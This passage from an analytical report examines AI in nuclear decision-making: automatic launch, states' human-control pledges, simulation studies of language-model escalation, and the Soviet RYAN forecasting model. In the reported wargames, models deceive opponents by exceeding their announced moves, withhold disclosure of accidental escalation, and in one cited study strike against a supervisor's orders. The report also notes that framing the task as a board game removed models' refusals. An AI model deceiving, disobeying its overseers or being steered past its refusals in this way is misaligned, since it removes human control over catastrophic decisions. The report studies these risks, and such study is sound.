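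The politicians thought Russia was no more likely to fire when a computer was in charge, yet more of them wanted to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for giving in to such an unusual threat. The result could also be due to chance. The nine-point difference is about ten politicians out of 117, and with three separate questions there is roughly a 6 per cent chance that at least one would show a difference this strong by accident.

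The experiments also leave out the hardest step for a real government, proving that the machine exists and is switched on. In their August 2026 article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a state would be unlikely to share its source code and would be tempted to bluff to get the benefit without the risk. They think an enemy might still back down if it believed there was a reasonable chance that the state's claim was true.

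Both researchers oppose building such a system. They warn that it could malfunction, be hacked or escalate a crisis, and they say their result is a reason to expect a country like Russia to consider one. They recommend stronger retaliatory forces, sanctions on any state that builds automatic launch, and NATO exercises to rehearse a response. The results offer little support for Lowther and McGiffin's argument, because the scenario tests a threat made during an invasion, and an American threat to answer a nuclear attack on the United States is already believable without a machine.

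### The case against any machine in the launch decision

Supporters of a complete ban on machine launch decisions make no exception for purpose-built systems, partly because they think somebody has to be responsible. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president would be responsible, having approved the responses and switched the system on. But the president would be deciding about a situation that had not happened yet. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that making a judgement in advance requires plenty of data for recognising the situation when it comes, and that data is missing here. A person who has to give the order at the time can notice that the crisis does not look like the one in the plan, and has a reason to check because they know they will be responsible for the deaths.

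The machine also could not be tested in the conditions that matter most. It would have no real nuclear war to learn from, and it would have to withstand an enemy deliberately feeding it false inputs, as AI Frontiers points out. Both problems affect narrow systems as well as general ones.

Speed makes the remaining errors harder to undo. The stock market recovered after trading programs drove down share prices in 2010, but a ballistic missile cannot be called back. If both sides had automatic systems, each might treat a mistaken launch by the other as a deliberate attack and retaliate.

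Depp and Scharre would extend the ban to a less obvious case, nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. A person who launches a missile has decided to strike, but a drone bomber could take off as a warning and patrol for hours before anyone decided to use its weapons. In the meantime, its owners would have to rely on its software and radio link. In 2017 a small US Army drone lost contact with its operators in Arizona and flew more than 600 miles, to Denver. The new American B-21 bomber will be able to fly without a crew. A general said in 2016 that it would always have one when carrying nuclear weapons, but Depp and Scharre wanted this to be official policy. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

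Two years later, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it had continued some nuclear projects, such as protecting command networks from cyberattacks. They also saw modest progress among nuclear powers towards agreeing on human control.

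### Would any leader hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers thinks the whole dispute is a distraction, because no leader would give up the most important decision of their life. An elected president who proposed it would face a public outcry. Dictators are even less willing to share power, and in China the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone, who is also the head of the Communist Party. The article cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which asked for a system to make nuclear decisions. (A secret project might not appear in published requests.)

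This argument is convincing for a leader who expects to be alive and in contact with the forces, but weaker for one who expects to be killed. A leader who switches on an automatic system before a possible attack extends their authority past their own death, and a dictator who distrusts his generals might rather leave the last order to a machine than to one of them. Schwartz and Horowitz say that claims of automation may be more believable from governments known to distrust their armed forces. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and at least one senior official wanted it fully automatic.

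In practice, though, AI Frontiers is probably right that the greater risk doesn't depend on a machine making the decision. It expects AI to make war more likely through arms races, deception and misjudgement, and weapons that leave people less time to think. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that even when commanders make the decision, they may be under pressure and choosing from a computer's menu of options that leaves out the creative ones. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

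A ban on all AI in nuclear warning would go too far, because some of it could prevent false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to remove false missile tracks, using each object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could detect a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings. These are narrow tasks that can be tested on plenty of ordinary data. Judging whether a real launch is an attack requires understanding the political situation, and Agahi doubts that AI systems understand it well enough.

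The wording of a system's output can also affect how an officer responds. Depp and Scharre imagine a program that spots a missile being fuelled. It could report "fueling", which is what it detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a guess about what the enemy intends. An officer who read "fueling" would be more likely to look for other evidence. Developers can restrict a purpose-built detector to reporting what it detects. A general language model can be told to do the same, but it could still report a guess about intent.

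### What the rules cover

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists at least one statement in favour of human control from every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine. Small differences in wording determine which systems a statement would rule out. The statements differ on whether they would allow a Dead Hand that a leader has switched on in advance, and whether they would allow a leader to make the final choice on the basis of a machine's warning or advice.

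| Statement | What it promises | Rules out a Dead Hand switched on in advance? | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes | Yes, but without saying what the person must check |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Discourages it | No |
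| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Unclear | No |
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons "at all times" | Probably | No |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility" and weapons stay under human control | Unclear | No |
| Russian report to the 2026 nuclear treaty conference | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | Unclear | Unclear |

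The American policy of 2022 is the strictest. It requires a person in every critical action, so it would exclude Lowther and McGiffin's system, even if a president had approved each response beforehand, and any system that fires unless somebody stops it in time. Britain and France accepted very similar language in a joint paper with the United States that August. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026, but its version calls for a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions and drops the words "all actions critical to". The change may only be meant to shorten the text, but a future government could read the new wording as requiring one person somewhere in the process.

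Biden and Xi's statement is looser, because a supporter of automatic retaliation could say that a leader who switches on a Dead Hand has kept control of the decision and made it in advance. Russia could say the same about Perimeter. It has objected to putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but different views among governments and experts about what that involves.

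None of these statements treats narrow systems differently from general ones. That is sensible for the launch itself, because the objections apply to both, but it is less helpful for advice. "Informing" the president could cover a program that matches infrared readings to known rockets or a language model that summarises the crisis and recommends a strike. The first is far easier to test, yet the policy requires the same human in the loop for both. Depp and Scharre list the questions the Pentagon would have to answer, including whether a person may simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation to the president and whether analysts must see the raw data. They also suggest requiring agreement between two independent AI systems built on different data, much as the United States already looks for agreement between satellites and radar.

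American law is weaker than American policy. Section 1638 states a principle, but the passage that the Arms Control Association quotes contains no ban. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed by a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives in April 2023, would have cut off funding for any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Depp and Scharre note a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision" for strategic missile defences. Such a law would keep a future president from dropping the rule alone. The think tank CNAS (2023) warned that commitments like the 2022 policy depend on circumstances, and that the United States sees little need for AI-controlled nuclear weapons partly because it does not see its rivals building them.

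### Talks in late 2026

The nuclear powers have had few serious talks about any of this. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026, and the conference that reviews the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. Officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty met in New York in October, but Kimball (2026), in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, reports that none of the governments has said what the officials discussed. The agenda France had proposed in April covered strategic risks in general, nuclear testing and the production of bomb material.

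On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Liang, 2026), their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks. Liang mentions no commitment on AI.

Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for more limits on AI in nuclear command and control. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject in 2025, but its resolutions do not bind governments. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference where the call was made, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

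Some researchers think AI is still one of the easier subjects to reach an agreement on. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments readily say they won't let machines launch nuclear weapons but have not formally renounced the option. It expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly enough that rules written now would still be useful years later. Horowitz, who directs the institute, and Schwartz have argued for a binding ban on automated launch. They concede that compliance would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, but think a public promise would give governments more to lose by cheating.

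AI advice would be harder to regulate than AI control of launch, because every nuclear power wants better intelligence and none will reveal its methods to rivals. Kimball proposes regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical talks on "firebreaks", which would block any AI action that could lead to nuclear escalation. Engineers would need to know which actions could do so, and how the systems behave as a crisis worsens, before they could design a firebreak.

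## Do language models escalate simulated crises?

Most of the evidence on how language models behave as a crisis worsens comes from games and quizzes in which they play or advise national leaders. Critics of general models rely mainly on this evidence. The models do escalate, occasionally to all-out nuclear war, but how much they escalate depends heavily on the rules and wording of each test. A single figure, such as the widely quoted 95 per cent, is therefore a poor guide to what a model would advise in a real crisis.

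### The 2024 experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model play all eight countries in an invented world. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations: peacetime, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. They scored each action from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

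All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the peaceful version, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat each chose nuclear attack in about 0.2 per cent of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later tuning on human preferences, chose it in 7 per cent of its actions. Its explanation for one nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Tuning evidently makes a large difference, so models that have had it removed are a concern.

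That experiment had no human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national-security experts to advise an American president, in 48 teams, during a simulated standoff with Chinese boats near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams of experts in the same crisis. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

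The mismatches did not all make the models more aggressive. All three were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But adding the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese boats. (The priorities ranked protecting American lives first, which may be why.)

Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that every member of a team was a strict pacifist, then that every member was an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the team's choices. This weakens the case for Peters's plan to give a model profiles of individual Chinese leaders, unless newer models are much better at using them.

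### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Every pair of models met six times and every model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

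In each turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. Assess the situation, including how far to believe the opponent.
2. Predict the opponent's next move.
3. Announce an intended move, then choose the real one, which could be different.

Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The models had 30 options, which Payne numbered from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. They saw verbal descriptions of the options but not the numbers. The side that chose the higher-numbered option gained territory, broadly in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of five points ended the game.

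Comparing the models' announcements with their moves showed how often they deceived each other. Claude's small moves matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which built up trust. But at moves numbered between 200 and 500, it exceeded its announcement 70 per cent of the time.

### What the 95 per cent counts

Peters and many others have taken Payne's study to show that AI players used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The paper gives that percentage for games in which both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". It gives the same percentage, or 20 of the 21 games, for "tactical nuclear use", which means the use of smaller weapons against military targets.

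So the headlines have some basis, but the count of tactical use is too broad because it includes every move numbered 450 or above. Move 450 is a limited nuclear strike, but moves 850 and 950 are threats to destroy the enemy's cities, which a model could make without having fired anything. Payne mentions three such threats. The share of games with a nuclear explosion in combat may therefore be somewhat lower than 95 per cent, though it is surely still high.

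The figures for individual models are lower because one side can cross a threshold while the other doesn't. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself twice.

| Share of a model's games in which it reached each level | Nuclear signal (125 or above) | Tactical use (450 or above) | Strategic threat (850 or above) | Strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
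| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out strategic war occurred only three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident escalated a move that was already close to it. Under the accident rule, any nuclear move, even a signal, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a move one to three steps higher. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", which the rule turned into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

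Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The model responsible always had the information that its move was unintended and was prompted to consider disclosing this, but no model told its opponent. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### No concessions

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, accounted for about 7 per cent of moves. After a nuclear signal or anything stronger, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

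Payne's rules partly explain this, because a country that concedes while its rival advances loses territory. But a symbolic gesture is only five points below returning to the starting positions, so it would have been hardly any worse for the country. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as fatal to their reputation.

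### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when there was a deadline. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons closer to the front) to 900, which is halfway between threatening cities and giving a final warning. It lost all four games without a deadline against the other models and won six of its eight games with one.

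One of those wins came in a contest over mineral rights, which would go to the side that held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used nuclear weapons. Its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

The games with deadlines also had more alarming briefings, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause. One briefing said that an enemy nuclear strike was coming and that success "requires decisive nuclear action", which might well lead a person to fire too. However, the briefing for the mineral contest did not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 used them both times it played that game. The average level of Claude's and Gemini's moves hardly changed between the two sets of games. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have reacted to the deadlines. A tester who tried only the open-ended games would have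 judged it a cautious model and missed how it behaves under the short deadlines typical of real nuclear decisions.

### Misreading the opponent

Payne also checked how well the models predicted each other's moves. On average, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. For comparison, all-out conventional war and moving nuclear weapons forward are 75 points apart. GPT-5.2 tended to predict milder moves than its opponents made, and Gemini predicted harsher ones.

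The most damaging errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In a game due to end after 12 turns, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. After GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat and did not carry it out, Claude wrote that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's threats as bluffs shortly before a nuclear attack, even though in one of those games it had written that the bluffing might be cover for a real strike.

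Israeli intelligence made much the same mistake in 1973, when it assumed that Egyptian exercises would not lead to war because earlier ones had not. A general model may be able to generate the right explanation and still predict that the pattern will continue.

### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate multiple-choice questions instead of a game. This avoided two problems with games, which reward winning and, when they are long, mix a model's tendencies with its opponent's. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and had to choose between no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. Eight models from American and Chinese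 companies gave about 380,000 answers in all.

Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random would have given a share of 40 per cent, because two of the five options were nuclear.

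In otherwise identical situations, the nuclear share averaged 31 per cent across the models when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference need not be a bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning the option of a strategic strike increased the nuclear share by four to eight percentage points for three models, and did not significantly lower it for any.

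The more basic problem was that the models were inconsistent. The researchers put every question to every model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and the five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others, so an officer who asked only once would not know that asking again could produce the opposite advice. DeepSeek switched in this way on 42 per cent of its questions.

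Asking a model the same question several times would show whether its advice varies, but not whether the advice is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

A buyer also can't assume that a model's behavior in a crisis predicts its behavior on other questions of nuclear policy. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether a state should build nuclear weapons, every model almost always answered no.

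### Reasoning in Japanese

The language in which a model works can matter even more than the wording, Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Launching them would win the game at once by destroying Beta, which could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and deliberately left out civilians and ethics. Each version was run 30 times.

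| Model and situation | Launched when prompted in English | Launched when prompted in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha far ahead | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha far behind | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Alpha far behind | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alpha far ahead | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, Alpha far ahead | 100% | 97% |

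Touchent then tried to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning's language, using Claude Sonnet in the scenario where Alpha was far ahead. With an English prompt, the model launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched 80 per cent of the time, so the language of the reasoning had the larger effect.

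In Japanese, Claude mentioned dead civilians and moral duty much more often in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent thinks this reflects how Japanese writers discuss nuclear weapons, since the language has a family of words for people and things that survived the atomic bombs.

Armed forces could not rely on Japanese as a safeguard, because five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Telling Claude to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already, raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. This result has been less noticed but is just as worrying for anyone who tests these systems.

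### Making a model more cautious

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other small changes should be able to make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using the peaceful version of Rivera's game. They ran the game ten times for each change with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

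Lowering the model's temperature from 1 to nearly 0, which makes it pick less probable words less often, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down ways of balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57 per cent and stopped nuclear attacks completely. Giving it fifty words of advice from the academic literature on escalation changed the score by only 8 per cent.

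Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence shows that an unprepared model run on default settings is a poor stand-in for one that a careful military has set up. But it comes from a single small model, and escalation still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a leader who gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

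A military might not want the most cautious setting, either. Wolfe's simulated Russia was instructed that escalation carried a penalty, and the experts found this Russia too reasonable to provide good practice. If a sentence in the instructions can make a model calmer, an officer who has already decided to attack can probably use the same method to make it more aggressive.

### A win at any cost

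GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the three studies that included it. It launched a nuclear attack in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, rarely went beyond nuclear signals in Payne's open-ended games, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The rules account for much of the difference. In Touchent's game, a nuclear attack carried no penalty and was certain to succeed. Payne's games gave territory to whichever side escalated further, while Jensen and colleagues' questions had no winner.

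Defenders of language models can fairly argue that when a model is told to win a game and makes the winning move, this shows only that it can follow instructions. In one of Touchent's runs, GPT-5.2's output included this reason, stating that the game did not penalize a launch.

But commanders also ask for plans that win, and they don't list everything they want to protect. A human planner knows without being told that destroying a defenceless country counts against a plan. In the English version with Alpha far ahead, Claude could win without launching but still launched in 12 of 30 runs. Such results are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in practice, but good evidence that some models ignore harms the prompt doesn't mention.

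### Do the models know it is a game?

A model may behave differently when it can tell that nobody will be hurt. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Presenting it as a game removed those refusals, which are a kind of safeguard.

Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation. The models still escalated, although country names like Red and Purple may have revealed that the scenario was fictional. People in wargames also know that nobody will die, so this objection applies to human wargames too. It is more serious for language models only if they distinguish fiction from reality more sharply than people do, which none of these experiments measured. A military user might also describe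 a real operation as a planning exercise, which would make the distinction useless.

### Missing human players

Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players to compare with their models, so the 95 per cent is hard to interpret. If retired generals had played by Payne's rules, with the same briefings and the same reward for escalating, some would probably have fired too. Lamparth's experiment is the only one of these that put experts and models through the same crisis, and they agreed on roughly half or more of the actions.

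Comparing models' moves with historical ones takes fewer resources. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland and compared their moves with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This method can assess the models' use of sanctions and troop movements, but it provides no comparison for nuclear attacks because none occurred in those disputes.

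Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between AI models are not wargames, because no people play them. In their view, wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so it is a "category error" to treat a contest between language models as one, since it yields information about models but none about leaders.

One proposed explanation for the escalation is the text the models are trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little about how to accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on the public texts therefore learns the exaggerated version.

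This is a strong objection to Peters and Keay, who want to learn how a nuclear crisis between people might unfold. It is much weaker for anyone deciding whether to let a language model advise a commander, because they need to know about the model itself.

### Models since replaced

Developers have released newer versions of all the models that Rivera, Lamparth and Payne tested. The tendency to escalate has so far persisted through such updates. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 models newer than those Rivera tested. Some of the models carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not help. Payne tested even newer models.

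The exact figures do not carry over from one model to another, though. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 behaved very differently in the same game, and so did Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. A military would have to test the version it intends to use many times, with its own prompts.

### Would a purpose-built system do better?

None of these studies tested a purpose-built system in the same crisis, so the comparison central to the dispute remains untested. They show that language models can escalate, but they are not evidence that a narrow system would escalate less.

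The nearest evidence is historical and does not favour narrow systems. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Those programs were much simpler than language models. Emery suggests this happened because they left out harms that are hard to express in numbers, and the same omission seems to have caused the problem in Touchent's game.

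Narrow systems have one advantage here. Lamparth and colleagues point out that mathematical methods for proving how an AI system will behave work only on smaller, task-specific systems. Builders might be able to prove that a planning system never proposes a strike outside a given area. They could also leave nuclear weapons off its list of options, whereas a language model can suggest anything it can describe.

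Many purpose-built systems, such as missile-warning programs, could not play these games, so the fair comparison is between language models and narrow systems that recommend actions, such as Smack's planner or an updated version of RAND's Sams and Ivans. The result would still depend on what the narrow system's builders rewarded. A planner trained to win Payne's game would presumably learn to escalate, because players gain territory by escalating.

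A better experiment would give teams of officers the same crises and the same intelligence reports. Some teams would work without AI, and each of the others would use a general language model, a language model joined to a simulator, or a purpose-built planner. In half of the crises an attack would be coming, and the rest would be false alarms or bluffs. Researchers could count both needless escalation and failure to respond, so that a system could not score well by always advising restraint. Some crises would have tight deadlines, and a concession would sometimes be the best move.

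Such a study would need many officers. If 30 per cent of teams without AI escalated needlessly, then by the usual statistical standards researchers would need about 120 teams of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 15 per cent. That makes 480 teams in all, ten times as many as Lamparth and colleagues had. Letting each team play several crises would reduce the number.

A trial without people would cost far less, though it could not show how officers respond to the advice. Rivera and Payne have both published the code for their games, so a company that thinks its planner is safer than a language model could already test the planner in those games.

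## Can any system predict a war?

Software can forecast some kinds of violence fairly well, mainly in places where fighting is common enough to leave a long record. Nobody has shown that any system can forecast a surprise attack by one major power on another. General language models now match skilled people at forecasting ordinary political and economic events, which strengthens the case for using them but doesn't show that they could warn a nuclear commander of a surprise attack. The Soviet Union once tried to build a machine to predict such an attack, called RYAN after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

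### The KGB's index of power

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed a computer model to warn when the United States might be tempted to strike first. The main account is a secret 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). According to the review, the model had 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees updated its data, and the state planning committee contributed classified figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

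The model combined all this into one number for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, with a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

The score measured strength but not intentions. The KGB assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. No such attack had ever happened, so the analysts could not check the weights or the danger line against a past case. The scale was also misleading because a peaceful economic boom in the United States could lower the score. If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would drop from 60 to 45. Growth of another eighth would take it to 40.

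PFIAB could not establish how much the model influenced the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union. It found no sign that the Politburo had made plans based on the score. But it suspected that a single scientific-looking number appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

### How the KGB's orders distorted its reports

From 1981, the KGB also told its officers abroad to watch for signs of an attack. East German intelligence helped with this work, and *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents translations of its files. In February 1983, the KGB instructed its officers in London to check blood banks, shelters, and the movements of people who made nuclear decisions. The KGB's list eventually contained 292 signs, including activity in the White House car park and the mass slaughter of cattle.

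Some of this was sensible. Soviet watchers, for example, found the two aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. But a sign is useful only if it appears more often before an attack than at other times, and nobody had data on that. If each of the 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any quiet month, about 15 would appear by chance in a typical one. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no weights or ranking in the catalogue, and no set number of signs that would count as a warning.

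The orders also affected the reports Moscow received. Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and their reports usually arrived without sources or context. Moscow took them as confirmation and asked for more. PFIAB calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle" and gives examples from London in March 1984. One officer had to forward a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable. Another report described a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting.

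Some of the people running RYAN saw the problem. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that they had to avoid "getting deceived" by the signs. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, wanted constant checks on whether there was really a crisis.

A modern system could get into the same loop. If an officer asks a language model every morning for evidence that a rival is preparing to attack, it will usually find something, and its tendency to agree with users makes this worse. A narrow system is less likely to have this bias, but its score will still rise if worried commanders send more drones to look for tanks and the software counts every sighting. Its builders could correct for this by recording how much searching people had done.

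### Did RYAN bring the world close to war?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) concluded that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, although how much was "difficult to gauge". Some Soviet units moved nuclear weapons to the forces that would deliver them and suspended most flights for a week, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. But American intelligence detected none of the large-scale mobilisation it expected before a war.

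Historians disagree about what this means. A study published by the CIA (1997) concluded that Soviet alarm was closer to genuine fear than to propaganda. The National Security Archive (2025), a private group that gets government documents declassified, cites a confidential Soviet military article from February 1984. In it, a colonel wrote that NATO's exercises the previous year had been hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack.

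Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the near miss is a myth. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence reports described the exercise calmly, and several senior Soviet officers later said that nobody had expected an attack. Miles also thinks RYAN was still a research project. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not yet been made. Officials did not settle the list of signs until 1986, and many of them distrusted the computers. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds this convincing and warns against relying on American files alone to judge what Soviet leaders believed.

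Miles is probably right that RYAN did not cause a crisis in November 1983, since the score of 45 and the London reports come from 1984. His case that nobody was afraid is weaker, because the KGB's archives are mostly closed and many of his witnesses were speaking years later. PFIAB and Miles may be describing different parts of RYAN, with the index of power already running while the system for tracking signs was unfinished. This would explain why PFIAB describes thousands of weights and Fischer found none. According to Miles, the programme had achieved nothing by the time it ended in 1991.

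### Forecasting smaller conflicts

Today's conflict forecasters have a large advantage over RYAN because they mostly predict things that happen often. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. Its software turned news stories into a list of events, such as one government threatening another, and used the list to forecast five kinds of trouble in each country: rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crisis and international crisis. Lockheed Martin, which built the system, advertised an accuracy of more than 80 per cent.

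A high accuracy figure can be misleading when the event is rare. If a country has a rebellion in 5 per cent of months, a program that always predicts "no rebellion" will be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every rebellion. A commander also needs to know what share of outbreaks the system warned about and what share of its warnings came true.

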